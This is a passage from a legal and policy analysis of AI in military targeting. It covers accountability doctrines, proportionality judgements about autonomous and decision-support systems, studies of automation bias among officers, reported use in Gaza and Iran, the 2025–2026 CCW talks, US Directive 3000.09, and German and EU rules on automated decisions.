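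Scharf and Bazzy discuss a different defence, mistake of fact. If an AI system misidentifies civilians as fighters, the operator still intended to strike the target, and in their view the issue is whether relying on the system was a reasonable mistake. This defence applies when software identifies a satellite dish as a radar. A commander who knew every fact about the radar and the residents, but accepted a bad opinion about whether the deaths were excessive, can't use it because he made no mistake of fact.

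Scharf and Bazzy say the Israeli strike on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, illustrates how AI complicates accountability. In late 2023, according to press reports they cite, an AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. But on this account the machine supplied only a location, and people decided that the buildings were an acceptable loss. A prosecutor could investigate that decision in much the same way if a human informant had supplied the location.

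For harder cases, Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt two existing doctrines. The first is command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that the system was properly designed and tested, and step in when it went wrong. Any punishment would fall on people, who could include developers and procurement officers as well as commanders. But the doctrine normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that a machine has no intent, so it is not clear what crime the commander failed to prevent.

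The other doctrine is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese rebel Germain Katanga as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied the attackers with weapons, knowing they were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly deploys a dangerous AI system could be similarly liable, with the system as a "digital co-perpetrator". The comparison is strained, because the provision used against Katanga concerns crimes by a group with a common purpose, and the staff who run a targeting system may have no criminal purpose.

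They reject strict liability, which would not require prosecutors to prove fault, because the treaty that created the court requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Even under their proposals, prosecutors would have practical problems. If the system has changed since the attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it reached its verdict. Prosecutors would also have to show that relying on the system was unjustified given its known limitations.

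Because of this last requirement, prosecutors might have nobody to charge when a machine that matches good commanders makes a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 strikes the commanders would wrongly approve 20, and so would the machine. With human commanders, prosecutors can examine the 20 decisions and might find that five were reckless. With the machine, the same number of people would die, but an officer who relied on a system that had been right 98 per cent of the time probably acted reasonably, unless something about that particular strike should have worried him. A bad system is easier for prosecutors, because they can charge people who knew about its faults and used it anyway.

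States would remain responsible. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues that military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for state responsibility. Survivors might therefore see the attacking state held responsible without learning who had decided that the deaths were acceptable. If engineers trained the model on verdicts from hundreds of officers, perhaps nobody made that decision. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. An army could reduce it by requiring a named general to approve how the model weighs lives against military gains and to defend that weighting in public, although the general would be answering for a policy rather than a particular strike.

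### The case for counting lives

People who care most about results may think much of this is about the wrong thing. The law exists to protect people, and a child who survives because a machine aimed better has no reason to regret that no officer weighed her life. Anderson and Waxman argue in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban would avoid some risks but create a less visible one, the failure to develop automation that might make attacks more precise and less harmful to civilians. They accept in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that nobody knows how large the gains would be, but say it would be "morally wrong not to seek" them. Lieblich notes that supporters of these weapons also point to human failings that machines lack, such as fear, prejudice and sadism.

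Anderson and Waxman expect autonomy to serve the aims of the laws of war in some settings and not in others. They warn that somebody will probably build and sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting, without accounting for civilians nearby. They therefore judge systems individually, arguing that an army should use one if it harms fewer civilians than the alternative and achieves the same military result.

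If the machine's verdicts only match those of good commanders, it cannot save lives by judging better than they do. It could still save lives by aiming more accurately, or by giving a mediocre or exhausted commander the verdict a good one would have reached. The argument from results is strongest for changes like these, because almost everyone can agree that they are improvements.

Whether a system kills "fewer" civilians also depends on whether people compare deaths per strike or total deaths. In another invented example, 100 strikes approved by officers kill three civilians each, and a new system reduces this to two. If the army then carries out 200 strikes because each one seems less harmful, the total rises from 300 to 400. Something like this may already have happened with remotely operated weapons. Wagner cites reports that they increase violence because armies launch attacks they would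 not have made if their own soldiers had been at risk.

The count of civilian deaths also depends on who is classified as a civilian. One Israeli officer, whom Scharf and Bazzy quote from press reports, said that Lavender's numbers kept changing because they depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. In a hypothetical example, a system scores everyone from 1 to 100, and the army kills 100 people who score above 70. If the army classifies them all as fighters, it will report no civilian deaths. If investigators think that only people who score above 90 are fighters, and 40 of the dead scored that high, they will report 60 civilian deaths. The army would then be using its disputed classifications as evidence that the system works, so someone other than the system's users needs to classify the dead.

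Even if we agree on how many civilians died, we can't tell from that count alone which system is better when the military results differ. A weapon that never fires would kill the fewest civilians. Suppose one system ends a campaign with 200 dead civilians and 10 dead soldiers on the attacking side, and another ends it with 150 civilians and 50 soldiers. The second saves 50 civilians, but 40 more soldiers die. To rank the two, we have to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, which is what people disagree about when they judge proportionality. Reaching Critical Will reported that a speaker at the Geneva talks warned that advanced armies might program in their preference for shifting risk away from their own forces. Greater harm to civilians could then come to be treated as proportionate.

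The argument from results sometimes avoids this problem. If a system kills fewer civilians than humans would in the same attacks, achieves the same military gains, loses no more soldiers, and does so however people classify the dead, it is better by any reasonable weighting. Someone who still opposes it has to say that human judgement is worth the additional deaths.

### Which evidence could change minds

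| Argument | What is in dispute | Evidence that could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot apply distinction and proportionality | Present ability | Results in new situations, checked by outsiders |
| Machines do not hold back | Ability, and who controls the settings | Records of refusals, and attempts by commanders to switch them off |
| Machines cannot exercise discretion | Ability, if the concern is the quality of decisions; who decides, if it is respect | Responses to unforeseen facts, and how well doubtful verdicts predict errors |
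| Only people have standing to judge | Who decides | Very little, though studies could show what people at risk from strikes want |
| Nobody would be responsible | Who decides, and who answers for it | Decisions by courts, and whether armies name someone who must answer |
| Machines would harm fewer civilians | Results, and how to weigh them | Independent counts covering the number of attacks as well as the deaths in each |

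Critics who raise only the first objection should say what performance would satisfy them, and supporters should say what record of failure would make them give up a system. The claim about standing doesn't depend on performance, so a person who holds it can consistently admit that the machine is as good as any commander. But most people who hold it probably also care how many people die as a result of keeping the decision human. Someone who would insist on a human decision if it meant one more death in a war might not if it meant ten thousand, so evidence about results could change what they think an army should do without changing their view of what a judgement is.

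## Can a human supply the judgement before or during the attack?

Someone who believes that only a person can judge whether civilian deaths are excessive can still accept some use of machines. A commander could make that judgement before launching a weapon that then applies only measurable limits, but this works only if little changes after the judgement. Or software could prepare the attack and leave the final decision to a commander, which works only if the software's preparation hasn't already determined that decision.

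### Who decides within the margin?

The lawyer Sebastian Wuschka's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015) began an exchange about the first arrangement on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog about international law. He points out that the reasonable-commander test leaves a "margin of appreciation", so two commanders can reach different answers about the same strike and both act lawfully. He thinks a robot could not choose an answer within that margin, because programmers cannot foresee every situation. They could assign each type of target a permitted number of deaths, but the value of killing a particular officer depends on the state of the whole war.

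Wuschka also considers a proposal that the robot pick at random from the answers its orders permit, on the grounds that human commanders differ too. The survey by Statman and colleagues gives this some support, since the officers' limits for the same headquarters varied widely. Wuschka rejects the proposal because he thinks it conflicts with the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing. He adds that a human commander's answer comes from conscience, even if another commander's conscience would give a different one.

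Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral student at Yale, agreed that machines could not do the weighing but argued that they did not have to. In *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), she wrote that an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a commander, so the reasonable-commander test applies to the person who sends it. Her example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The commander doesn't know which radar it will hit, but does know that it will attack only radars that match its settings, within a certain area and period, and so can judge beforehand whether those attacks would be proportionate.

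Rieke Arendt, another lawyer, replied on Völkerrechtsblog that this works because the Harpy has no choice to make. When it detects a radar, it fires. She would call it "automated" and keep "autonomous" for a weapon that might respond to the same input in several ways. She argues that an autonomous weapon, not its commander, would make the final judgement about proportionality. Since nobody has found a way to quantify proportionality, she concludes that such a weapon could lawfully attack only where it was unlikely to harm civilians.

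Arendt is right that a commander cannot judge an attack she cannot foresee, but Arendt's test doesn't reliably identify those attacks. An image-recognition program may respond to the same picture in the same way every time, and so have no margin in Arendt's sense, even though nobody can list all the pictures that would make it fire. A more useful test is whether the commander can describe in advance what the weapon might attack and who might be nearby. Crootof proposes a similar condition. She would allow the launch if the commander first determines that any action the weapon might take, within a defined area and a limited time, would be proportionate.

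### The bus at 10:40

Suppose that the enemy has parked a mobile radar beside a country road. At 10:00, two farm workers are mending a fence next to it. The commander expects a strike to kill them both and judges that this would not be excessive. She launches a weapon like the Harpy, which can circle for two hours and will dive when the radar transmits. The radar stays silent until 10:40, when a bus with 50 passengers has just stopped beside it. The weapon detects the signal and dives. (The details and numbers here are invented.)

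The weapon worked as designed, and the commander was right about the situation at 10:00. But the weapon could strike at any time until noon, so she needed to judge the whole two hours. Suppose that buses stop there at 10:40 and 11:20, for six minutes each. A bus is then present for 12 of the 120 minutes, or a tenth of the time. If the radar is equally likely to start transmitting at any moment, and a strike would kill everyone there, the expected number of deaths is

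2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7

A commander who could have checked the timetable but still expected only two deaths did not make reasonable use of the information available. She would have a better defence if the bus was unscheduled and was carrying people away from fighting that started after the launch.

The average of seven deaths also combines a 90% chance that the strike kills two people with a 10% chance that it kills 52. Under Crootof's condition, every possible action has to be proportionate. If 52 deaths would be excessive, the commander may not launch the weapon with these settings, even if she would accept seven. This seems stricter than the law on ordinary bombs, which may also kill someone who arrives unexpectedly. But the bus has two hours to arrive in this case, and a bomb may take only a minute to fall.

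The commander can keep her first judgement valid by limiting what the weapon may do afterwards. If she sets it to stop searching at 10:30, the expected number of deaths returns to two. However, it will then search for only a quarter as long, so it has a quarter of the chance of detecting a transmission from the radar.

She could instead limit the area to the hills behind the road, where no buses run. The weapon would then be useless against this radar and any other that stayed on the road. Restricting the target type to radars prevents the weapon from attacking the bus itself, which matters if buses sometimes carry troops, but it doesn't protect passengers who are beside a radar.

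Limiting the number of attacks matters because the value of one strike can depend on the others. Suppose three radars guard three valleys and the attacker's aircraft need only one route. Destroying the first radar might justify two deaths, but destroying the other radars would add little. If the commander judges each strike as though it were the only one, she may approve six deaths for a gain that justified two. She can avoid this by allowing only one strike, but her aircraft will then have no alternative route if the enemy moves another radar into the first valley.

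Engineers could also program the weapon to break off if it detects any vehicle within 100 metres of the radar. That would save the passengers, but a wrecked lorry would also protect the radar, and an enemy who learned of the limit could leave one there. The commander might do better to watch the road through a drone and recall the weapon when she sees the bus. She would need a working radio link and enough time to use it, and she would be judging the attack both before and during it.

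Judgement in advance therefore works best where little can change, such as in an attack on warships far from civilian shipping. Crootof herself would generally rule out long unsupervised missions and missions in unfamiliar territory, though an army might particularly want autonomous weapons for these.

### Choices hidden behind the screen

A decision-support system reduces the problem of the bus, because a person can decide shortly before the strike. But by then other people and the software they built have made many of the choices that shape the decision. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that armies underestimate this influence when they treat such systems as mere tools whose errors a human will correct.

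The radar beside the apartment block appears on the commander's screen because software gave it a high enough score as a military target, and someone had to choose the cutoff. The estimate of six deaths comes from another program. Dorsey says these estimates can draw on data from past strikes. If those data omit people who died later in hospital, the new estimate may omit such deaths too. If the screen shows only the number six, the commander cannot tell whether the likely range was five to seven or zero to forty.

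The system then lists ways to carry out the strike. Suppose the planners asked only for attacks possible within 12 hours. The list would include a large bomb or a small missile tonight, but not the same missile at noon tomorrow, when most residents will be out. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A commander with automation bias can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. If the noon strike is missing from the list, telling her to be more sceptical of the top recommendation won't help. She would need a list of what the system excluded and why.

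Even a complete list may contain a hidden evaluative judgement. Suppose the software takes each option's percentage chance of destroying the radar and subtracts w points for every expected death. With invented estimates, the options would score as follows:

| Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb tonight | 99% | 6 | 93 | 87 | 39 |
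| Small missile tonight | 95% | 3 | 92 | 89 | 65 |
| Small missile at noon | 80% | 1 | 79 | 78 | 70 |

Each option ranks first under one of the three weights, although the facts are the same. An engineer who chooses w decides how much military success is worth a civilian life. A commander who sees only the ranking may adopt that decision without knowing anyone made it. If she also sees the chances of success and the expected deaths, she can weigh them herself.

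The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, on whose work Dorsey draws, uses the term "choice architectures" for the ways a system influences people's choices by how it presents them. Woodcock is concerned that armies use these systems to reduce friction in human judgement. A slow argument between an analyst and a lawyer is friction in this sense, but during that argument someone may think of waiting until noon.

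Dorsey describes two further effects, anchoring and deskilling. Anchoring happens when an early number pulls later judgements towards it. If the commander has read an estimate of six and then learns that displaced families have doubled the number of residents, she might raise her estimate to eight when it should be 12. Dorsey thinks casualty cut-offs can have a similar effect. Through deskilling, commanders who repeatedly accept a system's recommendations may lose the ability to make difficult proportionality judgements themselves.

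She worries more broadly that people will come to treat proportionality as arithmetic. She overstates this when she claims that algorithms cannot handle uncertainty or incomplete intelligence, since many of them express their results as probabilities. Her point is stronger for the weighing itself, because a commander who knows how likely the deaths are must still judge whether destroying the radar justifies them.

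### Do officers defer to the machine?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a real targeting system to test how military personnel decide whether to approve strikes. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and the gap disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information.

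These results count against the common claim that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But officers could approve fewer strikes without rejecting the ones they should. An explanation that makes officers more willing to accept good recommendations might also make them more willing to accept bad ones. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change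 their answer. Because the task had correct answers, the study could distinguish justified trust in the advice from misplaced trust.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent).

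Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people more often trusted the AI too little than too much. That conclusion seems poorly supported. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. Because 516 is so close to that total, it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

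The experiment may also understate automation bias in a headquarters. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer may open a file that has the recommendation at the top. Armies could copy the experiment by asking officers to record a judgement before the software shows its recommendation. The participants' task was also to identify an aircraft, which is a question of fact. People might defer to advice more, or less, when deciding whether six deaths are excessive.

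The survey by Statman and colleagues found no sign that hearing a forecast of 30 deaths first had anchored the officers' limits. But that result doesn't show how officers would respond if software they trusted recommended a limit of 30.

Distrusting an automated system can be dangerous too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

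More accurate systems may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and alert officers catch 80 of them, leaving 20. A better system makes 20 errors in the same number, but the officers have relaxed and catch only five, leaving 15. The army makes fewer mistakes with the better system, but the officers who are supposed to supply the judgement catch only 25% of its errors rather than 80%.

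### Reported use in Gaza and Iran

On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, but that AI could cut processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Several years earlier, an army corps had used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps to identify targets, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

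Citing Bloomberg, Kahn and colleagues say that American forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 strikes on Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, and that such systems were a key part of how they attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This doesn't establish how long a commander considered each target, or whether the software contributed to any particular civilian death.

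Accounts of AI use in Gaza differ more sharply. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. The NZ Herald reported that Lavender gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. It also reported that several officers feared the technology's speed was concealing flaws, and that reports to senior leaders left out how the intelligence was obtained. If that is right, those leaders could not apply the extra caution towards machines that Shereshevsky found in his experiment, because they didn't know which intelligence came from a machine.

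Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports were probably wrong to say officers had only seconds to consider each person whom Lavender marked. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On this account, people made an evaluative judgement in advance for everyone with a high enough score. The system would then have the same weakness as the weapon circling above the road, because the commanders' judgement might not fit a case they had not foreseen.

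### More targets or better decisions

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about automation bias. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. At the AI system's rate, a commander working eight hours a day would have less than ten minutes for each target. *Programmed to Obey*, which Shereshevsky co-wrote, warned that autonomous weapons would not hold back from lawful attacks as soldiers sometimes do. Armies have also held back because they lacked the capacity to attack more. Decision-support systems could remove that restraint even if a person approved every strike and each one was lawful.

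Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and accepts that an army in a bitter urban war might attack just as widely without AI. In response, he suggests presuming that a strike prepared with these systems is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allowing the systems only for high-value targets. The first would replace part of a standard with a rule, but someone would have to choose the number. The second would require someone to decide which targets were valuable enough. He also warns that either might encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

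The same software could improve a commander's judgement. Chapa, who argues that armies have a duty to make better predictions, distinguishes between judging an attack by the evidence the commander had and judging it by what actually happened. Better predictions make the two judgements more likely to agree. He compares this with improvements in bombing accuracy. In the Second World War, about half of American bombs fell within 1,200 feet of the target. By the 1991 Gulf War, that distance had fallen to 30 feet for unguided bombs, at least in peacetime training. A commander who knows where the bombs will probably land can judge much better whom they will kill.

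Chapa is more cautious about deep learning, which uses large neural networks to find patterns in data. Neither the users nor the developers of such a system can predict exactly what it will produce. He argues that a commander can use a laser-guided missile without understanding modern optics, but needs some understanding of neural networks to recognise when they are likely to fail. He thinks practice with the software isn't enough. In the radar example, a commander who knew that the casualty model was trained on peacetime housing data would have reason to ask for a fresh count of the residents.

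Software could also give commanders more time to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, people would leave technical details to the system and spend more time on larger choices, such as whether they are complying with the law. Suppose a team used to spend ten hours preparing a strike and one hour discussing it, and software cuts the preparation to one hour. In the same 11 hours, the team could discuss that strike for ten hours, or prepare five strikes and discuss each for an hour. The reported pace of the strikes on Iran suggests that an army at war will be tempted to choose the five strikes.

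## Which decisions does the law keep for humans?

An army breaks no rule by using the time software saves to attack five targets instead of discussing one at length, unless the law reserves part of the decision for people. States have debated reserving part of it for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons. The parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. In civil law, German and European legislators have already named decisions that a machine may not make alone, but they set different limits.

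### "Assessment of legal obligations by a human"

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contains the wording the experts had provisionally agreed on. The central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

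The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself. States should also ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets.

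Most of these measures set limits that can be measured, like the 10:30 cut-off that would have saved the passengers on the bus. The legal assessment requires a value judgment, and the draft assigns it to a person without specifying when that person must make it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If so, a commander could meet the requirement by judging the whole two-hour search before launch.

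Human Rights Watch objected that the draft created duties to maintain human control but did not ban weapons that inherently lack it. A state with such a weapon could promise to use it only where little control was needed, whereas a ban would apply everywhere.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report at the end of a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it by insisting on late changes. These are the main differences from the December draft:

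| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment", as several delegates described it |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
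| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned, but included in a July 2026 draft | Removed |

The Washington Post reported one more deletion, a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack (summarised by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The nearest equivalent in the December draft is the human assessment of legal obligations. If that is the clause the Post meant, the experts removed the part that most clearly reserved an evaluative judgement for a person. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers each, made these changes behind closed doors on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

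The change in word order may matter too. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" can apply to both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it applies only to judgment. A timer that disables a weapon after half an hour could then count as control, even if nobody could recall the weapon earlier. During the final session, Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026). The new order at least keeps "human" with "judgment", which matters more for proportionality because a timer cannot decide whether deaths are excessive.

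A week later, delegates discussed the report at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which suggests that judgment before launch can be enough. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. France wanted more work on several gaps, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

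The experts also had to define which weapons all this applies to. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it for. He distinguished between a particular group of targets that officers have chosen, such as one enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. On his reading, a weapon that searches for any enemy radar in a valley is autonomous even though a person chose the category "radar".

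### Does the phrase add anything to the law?

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that the phrase does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read "must" in the report as restating only obligations each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept every duty in the Protocol as binding.

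If Turkey is right, the phrase requires only as much human judgement as the law already did. Article 57 of the Protocol places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the December draft confirms that obligations fall on states and individuals, "not on machines". But a person can use a tool to carry out a duty. An army could argue that a general who tested and approved a program for judging proportionality had done his duty, even if he knew nothing about the strike on the radar. A clause requiring a human to assess each attack would rule out that argument, but the Protocol does not clearly rule it out.

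Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of control. The United States praised the report for explaining how control and human judgment relate. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that the United States preferred something like guidelines over a treaty because it thought humanitarian law already provided a framework. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position.

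If existing law already requires a human to judge each attack, the states that consider existing law sufficient should lose little by accepting a treaty that repeats the requirement. If it doesn't, their position implies that such judgement is unnecessary. They could reply that fixed wording might forbid harmless uses of technology not yet invented, which is a standard objection to rules. India made a similar point when it told the meeting that any framework should keep pace with the technology and not impede legitimate research.

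The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law and includes its proposed ban on weapons that target people and its "by nature" limit on other weapons. Before the September session, it also asked states to keep the draft's detailed measures for human judgement, because they showed how to apply that judgement in practice. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

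### Two more years

At the CCW Review Conference in November 2026, a majority of the parties wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at two o'clock on the final night the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

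The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the experts will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. One possible forum is the UN General Assembly, where 163 states supported negotiations in an October committee vote.

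The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which ones states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons currently requires a person to make the proportionality judgement.

### "Appropriate levels" in American policy

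The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from manual control of a weapon. For example, an officer who decides how, when, where and why to use an anti-radiation missile can exercise judgment without steering it.

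The directive therefore uses another evaluative standard to reserve judgement for humans. Engineers can test whether a weapon has an off switch, but someone has to judge whether the switch gives the commander an appropriate role. For many autonomous weapons, the directive assigns that task to senior officials, who must approve the weapon before development and again before it is fielded. It exempts some defensive systems, including supervised ones that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The officials can consider a weapon's limits in detail, but they do so before anyone knows about the bus.

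The directive binds only the American armed forces, and the government can change it without consulting other states. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update within 90 days. According to 谭, the government had published no new version by late September. 谭 also cites the Post's observation that several clauses in the 2023 directive resemble those that diplomats removed in Geneva. If the Pentagon removes them too, American policy will no longer contain some of the provisions that the United States would not accept in an international text.

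### Germany's two exclusions

German law comes closer to separating measurable from evaluative criteria. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a machine to issue an official decision without human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of evaluation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

Discretion is an authority's freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions for acting are met. Suppose a homeowner has built an extension without a permit, half a metre too close to the boundary. A surveyor can measure the distance, but an official has to decide whether to order demolition, because German building laws generally provide that the authority "may" do so. The official has to consider whether a smaller alteration would solve the problem and whether demolition would be too harsh. A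 court can check whether the official considered the relevant interests and stayed within the law's limits, but it will not normally choose between two lawful solutions for the authority.

A margin of evaluation is leeway in judging whether a legal condition is met. For example, a law student's essay might have to be "adequate" to pass. A court can check that the examiner read every page, applied the usual standards and did not mark a defensible answer as wrong. But it will not replace the examiner's grade with its own, because the examiner, unlike the judges, has compared the essay with many others.

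Choosing between a bomb tonight and a missile at noon, when both are lawful, resembles discretion, and judging whether six deaths are "excessive" resembles a margin of evaluation. If a rule like section 35a applied to war, software could match the radar's signal to a known type, but it could not make either decision by itself.

However, German law does not reserve every evaluative criterion for humans. Under the trade code, an authority must close a business if the facts show that its owner is "unreliable" and closure is necessary to protect the public or the employees. "Unreliable" is evaluative, but the authority has no discretion, because it must act, and no margin of evaluation, because German courts decide for themselves whether the owner is unreliable. Section 35a's exclusions would therefore not stop a legislature from letting software close the business.

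This makes more sense if the owner can sue, because a judge will then redo the whole assessment. The exclusions cover decisions that a court would not fully redo, where a machine's judgement might otherwise be final. The residents of the apartment block have no comparable protection, because a court may examine the strike only years later, if at all, and cannot reverse it.

German law lets software decide tax assessments and social benefit cases unless there is a reason for an official to deal with a case individually. That can work well if a taxpayer's unusual explanation triggers a review, but someone has to program the software to recognise unusual explanations. The Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses this problem by requiring authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a person provides and the automated process would miss.

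### Article 22 and the size of the effect

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This test concerns the effect of the decision, regardless of whether the criterion behind it is measurable or evaluative. If a bank's software refuses every mortgage applicant who earns less than €3,000 a month, Article 22 applies because the effect is serious, even though income is measurable. It probably doesn't apply if a shop's software refuses a €10 refund because the customer's complaint is not "reasonable", which is an evaluative criterion, since the effect is too small.

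There are three exceptions. Companies may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European or national law may also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. So Article 22 does not always keep a grave decision for a human. It often lets the machine decide first and brings in a human only if somebody complains, which would be little use to people under an air strike. (The GDPR does not cover military operations.)

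Section 35a and Article 22 apply only when a machine decides without a human. If an official reads the software's recommendation and signs it, the decision may fall outside both provisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and gave the scores to lenders, who made the final decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

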